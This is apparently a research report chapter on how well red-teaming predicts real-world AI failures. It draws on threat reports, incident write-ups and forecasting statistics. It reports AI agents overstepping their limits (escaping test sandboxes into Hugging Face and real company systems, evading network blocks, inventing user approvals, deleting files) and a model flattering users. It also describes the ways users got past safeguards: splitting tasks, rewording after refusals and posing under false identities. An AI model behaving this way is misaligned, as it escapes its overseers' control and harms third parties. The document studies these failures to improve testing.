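Pliny, Amazon and 0DIN told others what they had found in Fable 5. Criminals and state groups rarely do that, so most public evidence about them comes from threat reports, in which developers describe the misuse they have detected and the accounts they have banned.

*Generative AI Misuse* (2024), by Marchal, Xu and colleagues at Google DeepMind, examined about 200 incidents reported in the media between January 2023 and March 2024. Most required little technical skill. People typically used widely available tools to imitate someone's face or voice or to fake evidence, hoping to sway opinion, commit fraud or make money. Few incidents involved attacks on the AI system itself.

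### How people got the help they wanted

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Apart from attempts by rival AI companies to copy Claude, it describes 36 cases, including influence campaigns, surveillance, hacking, weapons development and fraud. In 16 of them, Anthropic explains at least roughly how the users dealt with Claude's safeguards.

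| How the users got help | Cases |
|---|---:|
| Made requests that the safeguards allowed | 7 |
| Split a harmful project into harmless-looking parts | 4 |
| Reworded a request after a refusal | 3 |
| Claimed a false professional identity | 1 |
| Sent blocked requests to another company's model | 1 |
| Used a technical jailbreak | 0 |
| Not explained | 20 |

The sorting is approximate because users often combined approaches, and two of the four cases of splitting are based on a general remark about weapons developers.

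The seven cases in the first row involve little or no trickery. A procurement manager in Moscow asked for supplier lists, price enquiries and tender documents, apparently to get European goods to Russian military customers despite trade controls. Anthropic calls each of these requests "individually mundane". A Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which over 4,700 AI characters talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Its instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary companion app. In two other cases, researchers redesigned toxins with Claude's help. Anthropic's biology classifier let most of this work through by design, because the company built it to keep novices from making known weapons.

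Whether these cases contain failures of the model is debatable. Anthropic's rules forbid the dating scheme, but any single message from one of the characters might be acceptable in an honest role-play app. An internal red team that judges replies one at a time would not find the problem, because the deception lies in what the studio told its customers. OpenAI (2025) says it investigates this kind of case by looking at patterns of behaviour rather than isolated exchanges.

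OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes a Russian campaign in Latin America and an Iranian one that placed almost 100 articles under invented bylines. The Russian operators ran a supposed research centre whose local employees apparently did not know who they were working for. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the Russian operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them creating campaign material with it. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that they did use it to make fake leaked documents.

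OpenAI placed this campaign in Category 5, apparently on the six-step scale that researchers use for the reach of influence campaigns. It is the first operation OpenAI has disrupted at that level. Yet most of the help it got from ChatGPT was office work. The same is true of some accounts described in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) that posed as Americans and Chinese immigrants on social media. Besides posts, they asked for code to automate logins, help with lists of usernames, and edits to their work reports. Ordinary users make similar requests, so a model that refused them would be useless to almost everyone else.

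### Splitting, rewording and false identities

Claude refused nine out of ten obviously malicious requests from an Iranian developer of spying software. The developer then broke the project into ordinary web-development tasks and spread them over smaller sessions, where Anthropic's safeguards "performed less consistently". A red team that sent only obviously malicious requests would have recorded a 90% refusal rate and learned little about how the developer got the software built.

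A group in northern Yemen used the same approach to write guidance software for missiles and rockets. Its members hid the software's purpose and divided the work so that no single session revealed it. Claude's safeguards blocked many but not all of their requests. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong.

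Other users tried again after a refusal. A student at a Chinese police academy asked for a report on potential troublemakers, and Claude refused. After new prompts, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for the authorities to "control". A Turkish company that sold election manipulation in Malaysia negotiated milder wording whenever Claude objected. These users needed persistence more than skill. In a test that stops at the first refusal, both cases would count as successes for the safeguards.

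Only one of the 36 cases clearly depends on a false professional identity. In that case, a user in China posed as an American defence manufacturer while drafting specifications for an anti-torpedo weapon. The approach seems more common elsewhere. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that attackers often pose as security experts when they prompt Gemini, Google's model.

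Some users were surprisingly open with Claude about who they were. Iranian propaganda officials used foreign phone numbers and hid their location with VPNs, but then named their institutions and jobs in conversation. Users in two Chinese operations told Claude to act as an analyst serving the Chinese state, which was close to their own role. Golchin and Wetter argued that bad actors rarely word their requests as openly as the AdvBench prompts. That may be true of criminals, but officials who regard propaganda or surveillance as their job have less reason to disguise it.

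### Who uses technical attacks

The clearest technical bypasses in Anthropic's report come from other AI companies. Seven Chinese laboratories tried to copy Claude's abilities by training their own models on its answers. They particularly wanted its reasoning, which Anthropic partly hides. One laboratory tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting the reasoning. Most failed, but the laboratory used the successful ones in a larger campaign. Alibaba alone collected over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026.

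This resembles the work of an automated red team, so some real adversaries do search systematically when the reward is large enough. Google (2026) reported a similar division in February. It had seen no direct attacks on frontier models by advanced persistent threat groups, which are mostly state-backed, but private companies had frequently tried to extract its models.

Criminals also use prompt injection to steal credentials rather than to get past a refusal. A Russian-speaking group planted instructions in a system that an AI vendor used to evaluate models, and the system revealed its access keys. The group then tried similar attacks on about 30 AI companies in four days. Developers test for this kind of attack before release, although the weak point here was in a customer's system rather than in Claude.

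The absence of technical jailbreaks from the other cases is only weak evidence that they are rare. Even if the 16 explained cases were a random sample, finding no jailbreaks among them would be consistent with a true share of up to about 17%. The 20 unexplained cases include all five hacking operations, where a jailbreak would be most useful.

Many users evidently worked hard to get and keep access, which tests of a model do not cover. They bought access from unauthorised resellers, stole other customers' keys or opened new accounts after each ban. One producer of fake news in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts. When Anthropic banned a platform that served virologists in countries where Claude is unavailable, its operator returned within days. The operator also changed the platform to send sensitive biology requests to more permissive models from other companies.

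### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented case of an attacker getting past a model's refusals. In mid-September 2025, the company detected what it believes was a Chinese state-sponsored group using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to break into computer networks. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

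The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and that it was helping to test a client's defences. They had also built a program that split each attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning a system or checking whether a password worked, and gave these to several copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself. Anthropic describes no cipher or other technical jailbreak in the campaign.

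Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the practical work. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding a weakness and writing code to exploit it. A person then took two to ten minutes to review the result and approve the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours searching a company's database, copying account details and sorting them by their value to intelligence officers. The group relied mostly on freely available security tools.

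Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Claude hindered the group by exaggerating and sometimes inventing findings. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

At its busiest, the group's program made several requests per second, and Anthropic says it detected the operation because of this sustained activity. The company then spent ten days mapping the campaign, banning accounts as it found them and warning the targets. A slower attacker with fewer targets might have gone unnoticed for longer, and such attackers are also less likely to appear in threat reports.

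Anthropic doesn't name the model involved or say whether its testers had tried this approach. Its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, two models available at the time, covered malicious coding requests and hacking exercises. Such tests can measure whether a model refuses a harmful task and how well it can hack, but they don't establish that anyone had tested a long operation that used a false identity and a series of small tasks to hide its purpose.

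The general weakness was already known, since people who shared jailbreaks in 2023 were inventing roles for the model and claiming special authority. An internal team that knew this could still have failed to foresee how much the same pretence could get an agent to do on a real network. On the public evidence, the failure more likely came from a known weakness that Anthropic had not fully fixed than from a technique nobody had thought of. Anthropic later tested Fable 5 with an automated attacker that pursued one cyber task over many turns, which was closer to what the group did.

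### How much skill misuse requires

Later reports partly support the finding of Marchal and colleagues. Where developers explain how users got past the safeguards, the methods are mostly simple, such as lying, not stating a purpose or asking again. But the operations themselves have become more ambitious. In one of Anthropic's cases, a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates used Claude to search network equipment for unknown flaws, and one of the group's automated searches produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

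In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account from 0 to 100 based on the user's threat profile, Claude's contribution and the actual or potential damage. The user's technical skill correlated at only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so skill accounts for about 8% of the variation. The number of hacking techniques a user used was an equally weak predictor. The 2025 espionage group received the maximum score of 100, although it used no more techniques than several low-risk users did.

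These results show that skilled users were only slightly more dangerous than unskilled ones, perhaps because Claude supplied much of the skill. They don't show that most users were unskilled. About 69% of the accounts used Claude to develop tools, mostly malware, and only 6.5% used it to move through a network they had already entered. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33.5% in the first half of the period to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

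Townsend (2026), in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, reports that Google sees a similar trend, with criminals and state groups increasingly using AI to automate their attacks and carry them out on a larger scale. The difference between 2024 and 2026 is not a measured change, because the two samples would have looked different even if they came from the same year. Marchal and colleagues collected news stories, many of them about fake images and voices, while Guru and colleagues examined the hidden activity of people who wanted to hack.

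### What threat reports leave out

A threat report can include only misuse that the developer noticed. Anthropic points out that open malice is often a sign of an unsophisticated user, since skilled users can make each request look innocent. If so, detected cases underrepresent people who split a harmful task into innocent-looking requests. An attacker whose technical jailbreak also hides the conversation from the monitoring system might not appear at all.

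Companies then choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says that its 36 cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel that it has found. Guru and colleagues selected accounts for which they had enough detail to identify the hacking techniques. These choices bias the published cases towards elaborate operations. This offsets the bias of detection towards clumsy ones, but nobody outside the companies can tell by how much. The table of 36 cases therefore shows which approaches occur but is a poor guide to how common each one is.

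Each company also sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) notes that attackers typically combine AI with websites and social media accounts and rarely use only one platform. No single developer's red team could have reproduced the whole scheme run by the Chinese dating studio, which used Claude for conversation, a second company's model to suggest replies for the real people on its apps, and a third model for pictures.

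Developers rarely say whether they already knew of a weakness, which is the most serious gap in the evidence for judging internal red teams. Anthropic comes closest to saying so in the biology cases. It had deliberately let its classifier allow some kinds of toxin research, and it had put looser safeguards on the older models that a researcher used to plan experiments on bird flu. It therefore knew of these weaknesses and left them in place. In the Chinese surveillance cases, Anthropic says only that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly". Even a complete list of misuse would not be enough to calculate an internal team's recall (the share of exploited weaknesses it had already found) without the dates when testers first found each one.

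### The case for testing rare harms

Some will reply that a red team should try to prevent the worst outcomes, which are rare and may never have happened before, rather than match common misuse. Suppose that fraud with a chatbot causes $10,000 of damage a thousand times a year, while an engineered epidemic has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year from fraud and $1 billion from the epidemic. A team that worked only on the epidemic would have chosen well, even though it would find almost none of the failures that outsiders exploit.

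Anthropic's biology cases give this argument some support. The strong classifiers on its newer models pushed the bird flu researcher to two weaker models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic believes gave mostly clerical help. The company also found no malicious cyber activity on Fable 5 or the Mythos models, but this is weaker evidence because Fable 5 was on sale for only part of the period and attackers may have found the older models good enough.

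The argument justifies choosing harms by their severity, but not assuming that people will use unusual methods to cause severe harm. The espionage group and the missile developers, who were among the most dangerous users in these reports, used false identities, hid their purposes and divided up their tasks. Anthropic's bounties mostly rewarded finding a single jailbreak that would get a model to answer a whole set of forbidden questions. Testers looking for that may never try to obtain missile software one innocent-looking piece at a time.

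## Failures that appear without an attacker

Ordinary users can also run into serious failures, because harm can come from how a system carries out an honest request. A red team that only imitates attackers will find such failures mostly by accident.

### GPT-4o's flattery

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive plans. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for this tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks.

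The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so these ratings can teach a model to flatter. In an early assessment, OpenAI said the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Its first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

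Before the release, OpenAI ran the combined model on fixed sets of test prompts, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people rate and use two versions of a product, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers who talked with the model felt that it was slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy.

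OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. The company reserved red teaming for its most advanced models and risky new products. It expected this update to be fairly subtle, so it may not have done any red teaming on it.

OpenAI then released the model despite a few testers' unease, because the test results were good and users in the trial had responded well. By Sunday 27 April it could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

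The A/B test was a poor check for this failure because it relied partly on the same kind of rating that had helped to cause it. A model that has learned to please its raters will get high ratings, so a larger trial would have measured their approval more precisely without revealing the problem. The training and the test shared a flaw, much as several of Knight and Leveson's programmers shared a misconception that let their mistakes survive testing.

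Of the four possible outcomes for a failure, this case is closest to a missed one, since nobody had identified the sycophancy before release. But if a tester's feeling that something is wrong counts as a finding, OpenAI found the failure and did not fix it. The company's response fits the second reading, since it now says it will block releases based on such impressions even when the A/B results look good. It has also added tests for sycophancy.

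Microsoft had a similar surprise earlier, with the chatbot it added to its Bing search engine in February 2023. In a conversation that lasted about two hours, the chatbot told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Roose had asked some provocative questions, but other users also got hostile or emotional replies in long conversations. Microsoft said very long chats could confuse the model, and it temporarily limited each conversation to five questions. A test made up of short exchanges would have missed most of these replies.

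### Agents that overstep ordinary tasks

Agents can do more direct damage than models that only write text, because they can also delete files and run programs. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent system users* page lists the case of Matt Shumer, an AI investor who reported in July 2026 that an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted most of the files in his home directory after he asked it to clean up.

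That was apparently an accident, but *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the AI evaluation organisation METR, covers agents that knowingly went against what their users wanted. In 25 of its 44 cases, the agent both exceeded its task and concealed something. Nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without trouble in the same period, so the catalogue shows that such failures happen but not how often.

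Anthropic has a better idea of the rate inside its own company. Its staff used Claude Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable 5, before release, and an automated system checked most of that traffic, along with transcripts of tests. According to the system card, Anthropic found the model getting around restrictions to finish a task in less than 0.01% of the monitored completions. In one case, the model evaded a block on network access and wrote in its reasoning that this could count as evading a security control. In another, it invented a user message approving a change to an experiment, then made the change.

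People who tried the model before release had also reported imaginary approvals, so two separate searches found the same kind of failure without anyone having to think of it in advance. The method works best for programming, which Anthropic's staff do every day, and would be much less likely to reveal how the model treats a lonely teenager. A failure rate below 0.01% can also produce many failures. At 0.01%, ten million completions would include a thousand.

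Anthropic tested for destructive actions using internal coding sessions in which Claude models had done damage without proper authorisation, such as deleting files or altering a live database. It cut off each session just before the damage and had several models continue for up to eight actions. Another model simulated most of the results, so nothing real was at risk. Mythos 5 acted destructively more often than Opus 4.8, and its actions tended to have wider effects, for example on shared databases instead of local code.

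Anthropic noticed a bias in this kind of test in earlier experiments. A model does worse when it continues its own sessions, because those sessions were chosen for its failures. A developer that tests a new model only on its predecessor's failures will therefore tend to make the new model look safer by comparison. Anthropic reduced the bias by taking sessions from several models and averaging the results.

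In the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task. Monitoring of internal use still caught rare workarounds.

### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped from an isolated environment during tests of their hacking skills and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The models were looking for solutions to the test problems, and no one had told them to attack Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets, such as access credentials, in OpenAI's systems.

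According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had tested the isolated environment, but the agents got out through flaws that nobody knew about. OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these tests. It created its first test of how readily a model compromises the infrastructure around it after the incident. The account mentions no earlier red-team exercise with that aim.

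OpenAI nevertheless had warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents going online without permission and leaving messages for one another in a shared system. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and the staff on duty decided to let the test continue, Axios reports. The security team made repairs in early July after the agents overloaded the shared system, but by 8 July the agents had found new ways to communicate and get online. OpenAI had therefore found parts of the weakness weeks before repairing them, and its repairs were incomplete. The leaders who handled the repairs did not know that the agents had been exchanging messages or what this meant.

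A red team that tested only the finished product would probably have seen little of this behaviour. In OpenAI's new test, models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. Task difficulty also mattered. The test included 898 problems, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these 198 made up 93% of the problems that agents discussed in their messages. Testers could look for similar failures by giving agents impossible tasks and checking whether they stop.

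Failures also occur on tasks that agents could complete as intended. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which some agents exceeded their instructions on such tasks. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the agents did not break out of their test environment.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained access to the real systems of three organisations in six of those runs. In the most serious incident, Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and reached several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran.

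Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with the firm that supplied the test environment had left the connection open, so the models did not have to break out of anything. They responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that the targets were real and carried on. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. A newer research model stopped. This is weak evidence of improvement, because there was only one incident per model.

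Anthropic had missed the problem since at least April. An ordinary red team repeating tests at random would have had little chance of finding it. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a sample of 1,000 runs would include at least one such case only about 4% of the time. But four of the six runs used the same scenario, in which the invented target shared its name with a real company's website. Someone who checked the network connections, or searched for real companies with the invented names, could have found the danger without running a model.

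Like OpenAI with GPT-4o, Anthropic had the relevant records before it checked them for the right problem. Once reviewers started looking for unauthorised internet access, the company identified all three incidents by the following day. Two of the affected organisations had not noticed the intrusions, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its report.

### How well replayed conversations predict failures

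OpenAI's replays of past conversations reduce the need to guess what users will ask. By December 2025, the company was calling this approach "production evaluations". *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* gives the fullest account of its accuracy.

Each replay stops at a randomly chosen user message, and the new model writes only the next reply. Another model labels these replies for known kinds of failure. The share of replies with a given failure is the forecast of its rate after release. A separate automated audit looks for failures that nobody has listed yet. After release, the researchers apply the same labels to real replies and compare the rates with the forecasts.

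Across three releases, predicted and actual failure rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The table gives some results for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 replies.

| Failure | Previous model | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about the use of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
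| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Invented facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast that lying about tools would triple was almost exactly right. The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. This behavior was 21 times as common as predicted. The researchers traced most of their largest errors to differences between the software they used for the replays and the software behind ChatGPT. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

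A developer could also assume that every failure will stay as common as it was in the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the replays were more accurate than that assumption on 11 of the 20 kinds of failure, but their average score was no better. They were more accurate on 8 of the 11 failures whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where accuracy matters most. A developer cannot know before a release which failures those will be.

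Some of the forecasts were also made under conditions that a developer would not face. OpenAI registered its first GPT-5.4 forecasts before the release in March 2026, then replaced them in April, after improving its method but before looking at the real rates. The 92% success rate in predicting the direction of large changes comes from only 13 cases across three releases.

Emotional reliance is one of the tracked failures most like sycophancy, so its forecast is particularly relevant to GPT-4o. The replays predicted a slight fall, but the rate rose to about two and a half times its previous level. One possible reason is that each replay covers a single reply in a conversation that an older model shaped. A single reply may not show that a new model gradually draws a user into dependence or becomes stranger as a conversation goes on. However, simulating several turns did not improve the forecasts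 much in preliminary experiments.

Replays would have shown how the sycophantic update answered people who wanted advice, but OpenAI would still have needed a label for sycophancy or an audit able to recognise it. The researchers found that their audit would have caught calculator hacking before it first appeared in GPT-5.1. That is encouraging, but calculator hacking is a single, fairly common failure that they already knew about when they ran the audit.

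Replays also give models fewer clues that they are being tested. This matters because models that suspect a test may behave differently, as OpenAI has already seen in some of its alignment tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts, it classified at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.1% of the replays and 5.4% of real conversations.

### Forecasting rare failures

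Even a million replayed conversations are too few to reveal the rarest failures. If a model does something catastrophic once in every ten million conversations, a replay of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a way to estimate such risks from much smaller tests. A model that refuses a request 999 times may comply the next time, so Jones and colleagues estimate how likely each query is to cause a failure, whereas most tests record only whether the model failed. Even if a test produces no failures, these probabilities show which queries came closest to causing one.

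Most of the danger usually comes from a few queries with unusually high probabilities, and a larger set of queries will tend to include worse ones. Let *Q*(*n*) be the probability of failure that only one query in *n* reaches. Jones and colleagues found that it often follows a simple pattern:

$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

They estimate the constants *C* and *k* from the ten riskiest queries in the test and then use the formula for larger values of *n*.

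Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. One in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million (10<sup>−6</sup>) chance of causing a failure, and one in 1,000 has at least a one-in-10,000 (10<sup>−4</sup>) chance. As *n* grows tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. According to the formula, it will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase in *n*. One query in 10,000 should then have about a 0.2% chance of causing a failure. The developer would probably have seen no failures in the test, but the worst of 100,000 user queries would be expected to have about a 1.7% chance of causing one. Small probabilities also add up over many queries, so a failure can be likely even if no single query is especially dangerous.

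Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests, written by another model, for help with dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, the average error in predicting the worst query's risk was a factor of about 50. The method underestimated that risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. This is an important improvement for a safety test because an underestimate gives false reassurance.

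For most of these tests, the researchers measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, which takes much less computation than generating and judging many answers. In a smaller experiment with complete answers, they predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time, and were right in 75% of cases.

The researchers also tested the method on failures that occur without an attacker. They gave a model 100,000 sets of instructions for ordinary jobs, such as assisting with sales or medicine, and asked it multiple-choice questions about whether to seek power or avoid being switched off. They tried to predict how many sets of instructions would lead it to choose a misaligned action, based on a small test in which none had. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 on average, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler forecasting model. However,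 a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not reliably predict what it does as an agent.

The formula assumes that queries after release come from the same mix as those in the test, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the mix changes. They suggest drawing test queries from past use, which would combine their method with something like OpenAI's replays. But use can change quickly. When OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, it said people had begun to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year earlier. Conversations from a year earlier would have contained fewer of the exchanges where flattery could do the most harm.

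## How to measure the overlap

Measuring an internal team's recall directly would require a complete list of the failures outsiders can reach in an AI system, and nobody has one. But statistical methods can estimate how much is missing from an incomplete list, and a developer can also compare its own dated records with what outsiders later find.

### Capture-recapture

Biologists use capture-recapture to count wild animals. They catch some, mark them, let them go and later catch a second group. If a fifth of the second group carries marks, the first catch was probably about a fifth of the population. Software engineers began using the method in 1992 to estimate how many faults an inspection had missed, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. Each inspector's list of faults counts as one catch.

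If one group finds *n*<sub>1</sub> failures, another finds *n*<sub>2</sub>, and *m* are on both lists, the estimated total is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

The formula assumes that the first group found the same share of all failures as it did of the failures the second group found. That is wrong if the same failures tend to be easy for both groups to find. In the earlier hypothetical system with 100 failures, each group finds 26, but the estimate depends heavily on which failures are easy for each group.

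| Which failures are easy | Shared | Found by either group | Estimated total | Estimated unfound | Truly unfound |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The same 20 for both groups | 17.0 | 35 | 40 | 5 | 65 |
| No relation between the two groups | 6.8 | 45 | 100 | 55 | 55 |
| A separate 20 for each group | 4.2 | 48 | 161 | 113 | 52 |

When the same 20 are easy, the internal team finds 65% of what the outsiders find but only 26% of everything. Dividing its 26 finds by 65% gives 40. When the easy sets are separate, the team finds only 16% of what the outsiders find, and the estimate is too high. The covariance from the earlier formula gives the size of the error:

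$$\hat{N} \approx N \times \frac{\bar{a}\,\bar{b}}{\bar{a}\,\bar{b} + \mathrm{Cov}(a,b)}$$

With shared easy failures, the fraction is 0.0676 / 0.17, or about 0.4. A developer whose red team closely resembles its adversaries will therefore have good recall but will greatly underestimate how many failures remain.

The developer cannot detect this error from two lists alone. If a system had only 40 failures, all equally hard to find, two groups that each found 26 would also typically share about 17. To tell these cases apart, the developer needs other evidence, such as results from a third group that searches differently.

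Recall, here 17 out of 26, doesn't depend on the estimated total. Capture-recapture also estimates how many failures neither group has found. It requires both groups to attack the same version without exchanging information. If the developer fixes the first group's findings before the second group starts, the two lists may have no failures in common, and the formula then divides by zero.

### How well it worked in software inspections

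*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) checked the method against known totals. It used two experiments in which 25 professionals at a NASA centre had looked for defects in requirements documents. The organisers had put 15 to 29 defects found in earlier work back into each document. Briand and colleagues combined the inspectors' lists in many ways to simulate teams of different sizes.

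Most estimates were too low. With two or three inspectors, none of the six versions of the method met the study's standard, which was a typical error of at most 20% and no wild overestimates. The best version for three inspectors typically gave estimates 27% too low. For four or more inspectors, the study recommends the jackknife version, which uses the number of inspectors who found each defect and allows some defects to be harder to find than others. Its estimates still varied considerably from team to team.

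Comparing one internal team with one group of outsiders gives only two lists, which is the weakest case. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated this case with 30 defects and 1,000 inspections for each combination of skill and difficulty. With two equally good inspectors, the basic formula typically underestimated the number of defects by about 3% when all were easy to find, and by 57% to 60% when 20 of the 30 were hard.

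When all 30 defects were hard to find and the inspectors were average, the inspectors found no defects in common in 924 of the 1,000 inspections, so the formula gave no estimate. A correction by the statistician Chapman adds one to each count and then subtracts one from the result. It always gives an estimate, but here the typical estimate was 85% too low.

Grouping failures by difficulty can improve the estimate. In the 100-failure system with shared easy failures, separate estimates for the easy and hard groups give 20 and 80, which add up to the correct total. But nobody knows beforehand which failures are hard, so Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam grouped faults using the inspection results in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*. According to Briand and colleagues, the inspectors in that experiment looked for 38 planted language errors in a text. Putting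 errors found by more than 40% of inspectors in a separate group improved the estimate, but it was still too low.

A poor estimate can still lead to the right decision. El-Emam and Laitenberger describe a company that wants its inspections to find at least 57% of defects. If inspectors find 20 of 30 defects and the method estimates a total of 24, the company will think they found 83% when they found 67%. Both figures are above 57%, so the company correctly decides not to inspect again. A developer could use capture-recapture in the same way to decide whether to keep testing, provided it remembers that the estimate will probably be too low if its testers think alike.

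### Good-Turing estimation

A count of remaining failures does not show how many people they will affect. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, point out that ten bugs in an obscure menu may affect fewer users than one bug on the sign-in screen. They estimate the chance that the next user will encounter a bug that testing missed.

Their method is Good-Turing estimation, which I. J. Good published in 1953. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) traces it to his work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime code-breaking centre. The input is a record of *n* occasions on which someone met a failure, including repeated meetings with the same one. If *f*<sub>1</sub> failures appear exactly once in the record, the chance that the next occasion will involve a new failure is about

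$$\hat{U} = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

The reason is that the formula gives the share of occasions that would have surprised someone who had seen only the others. An occasion counts as a surprise if its failure appears nowhere else in the record.

In one simulation, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas created 20 equally common bugs and drew 50 encounters at random. Over many runs, the estimated chance that the next encounter would be with a new bug averaged 0.081, and the true chance averaged 0.077. With 25 encounters, the averages were 0.293 and 0.277.

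The estimate is an upper bound only on average. With 50 encounters, it was below the true value in 43% of runs, so a developer cannot treat a single result as a safe limit. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a mathematical guarantee that holds for any mix of common and rare failures but is very loose for small samples. At 95% confidence, it limits the error to 74 percentage points for 50 observations and about 5 points for 10,000. Actual errors will usually be much smaller.

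### Whose search the estimate describes

The Good-Turing result applies only to the population that produced the observations, so estimating what the next user will encounter requires observations from users. An estimate based on an internal red team's observations covers only what that team will find next.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the same formula to fuzzing. Böhme ran a fuzzer on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used image library, and counted the different paths that inputs took through the code. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about one in 142,000. After 24 hours, the chance had fallen to about one in 1.3 million.

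The fuzzer had not caused a crash. Any input that caused one would have counted as something new, so these figures are also upper limits on the chance that the next input would crash the program. But Böhme states that such claims hold only for inputs this fuzzer can generate from its starting files. An attacker who studies the code or starts from other files may find a crash much sooner.

The difference matters a great deal for red teams. Suppose an internal team's successful attacks fall equally on 20 failures. After 200 successes, the team will almost certainly have seen each failure more than once, and its estimate of the chance that the next success exposes a new failure will be practically zero. But if outsiders' attacks fall on 20 other failures, their next success is certain to expose one the team hasn't seen. Kaur's limit for a clean benchmark result has the same restriction.

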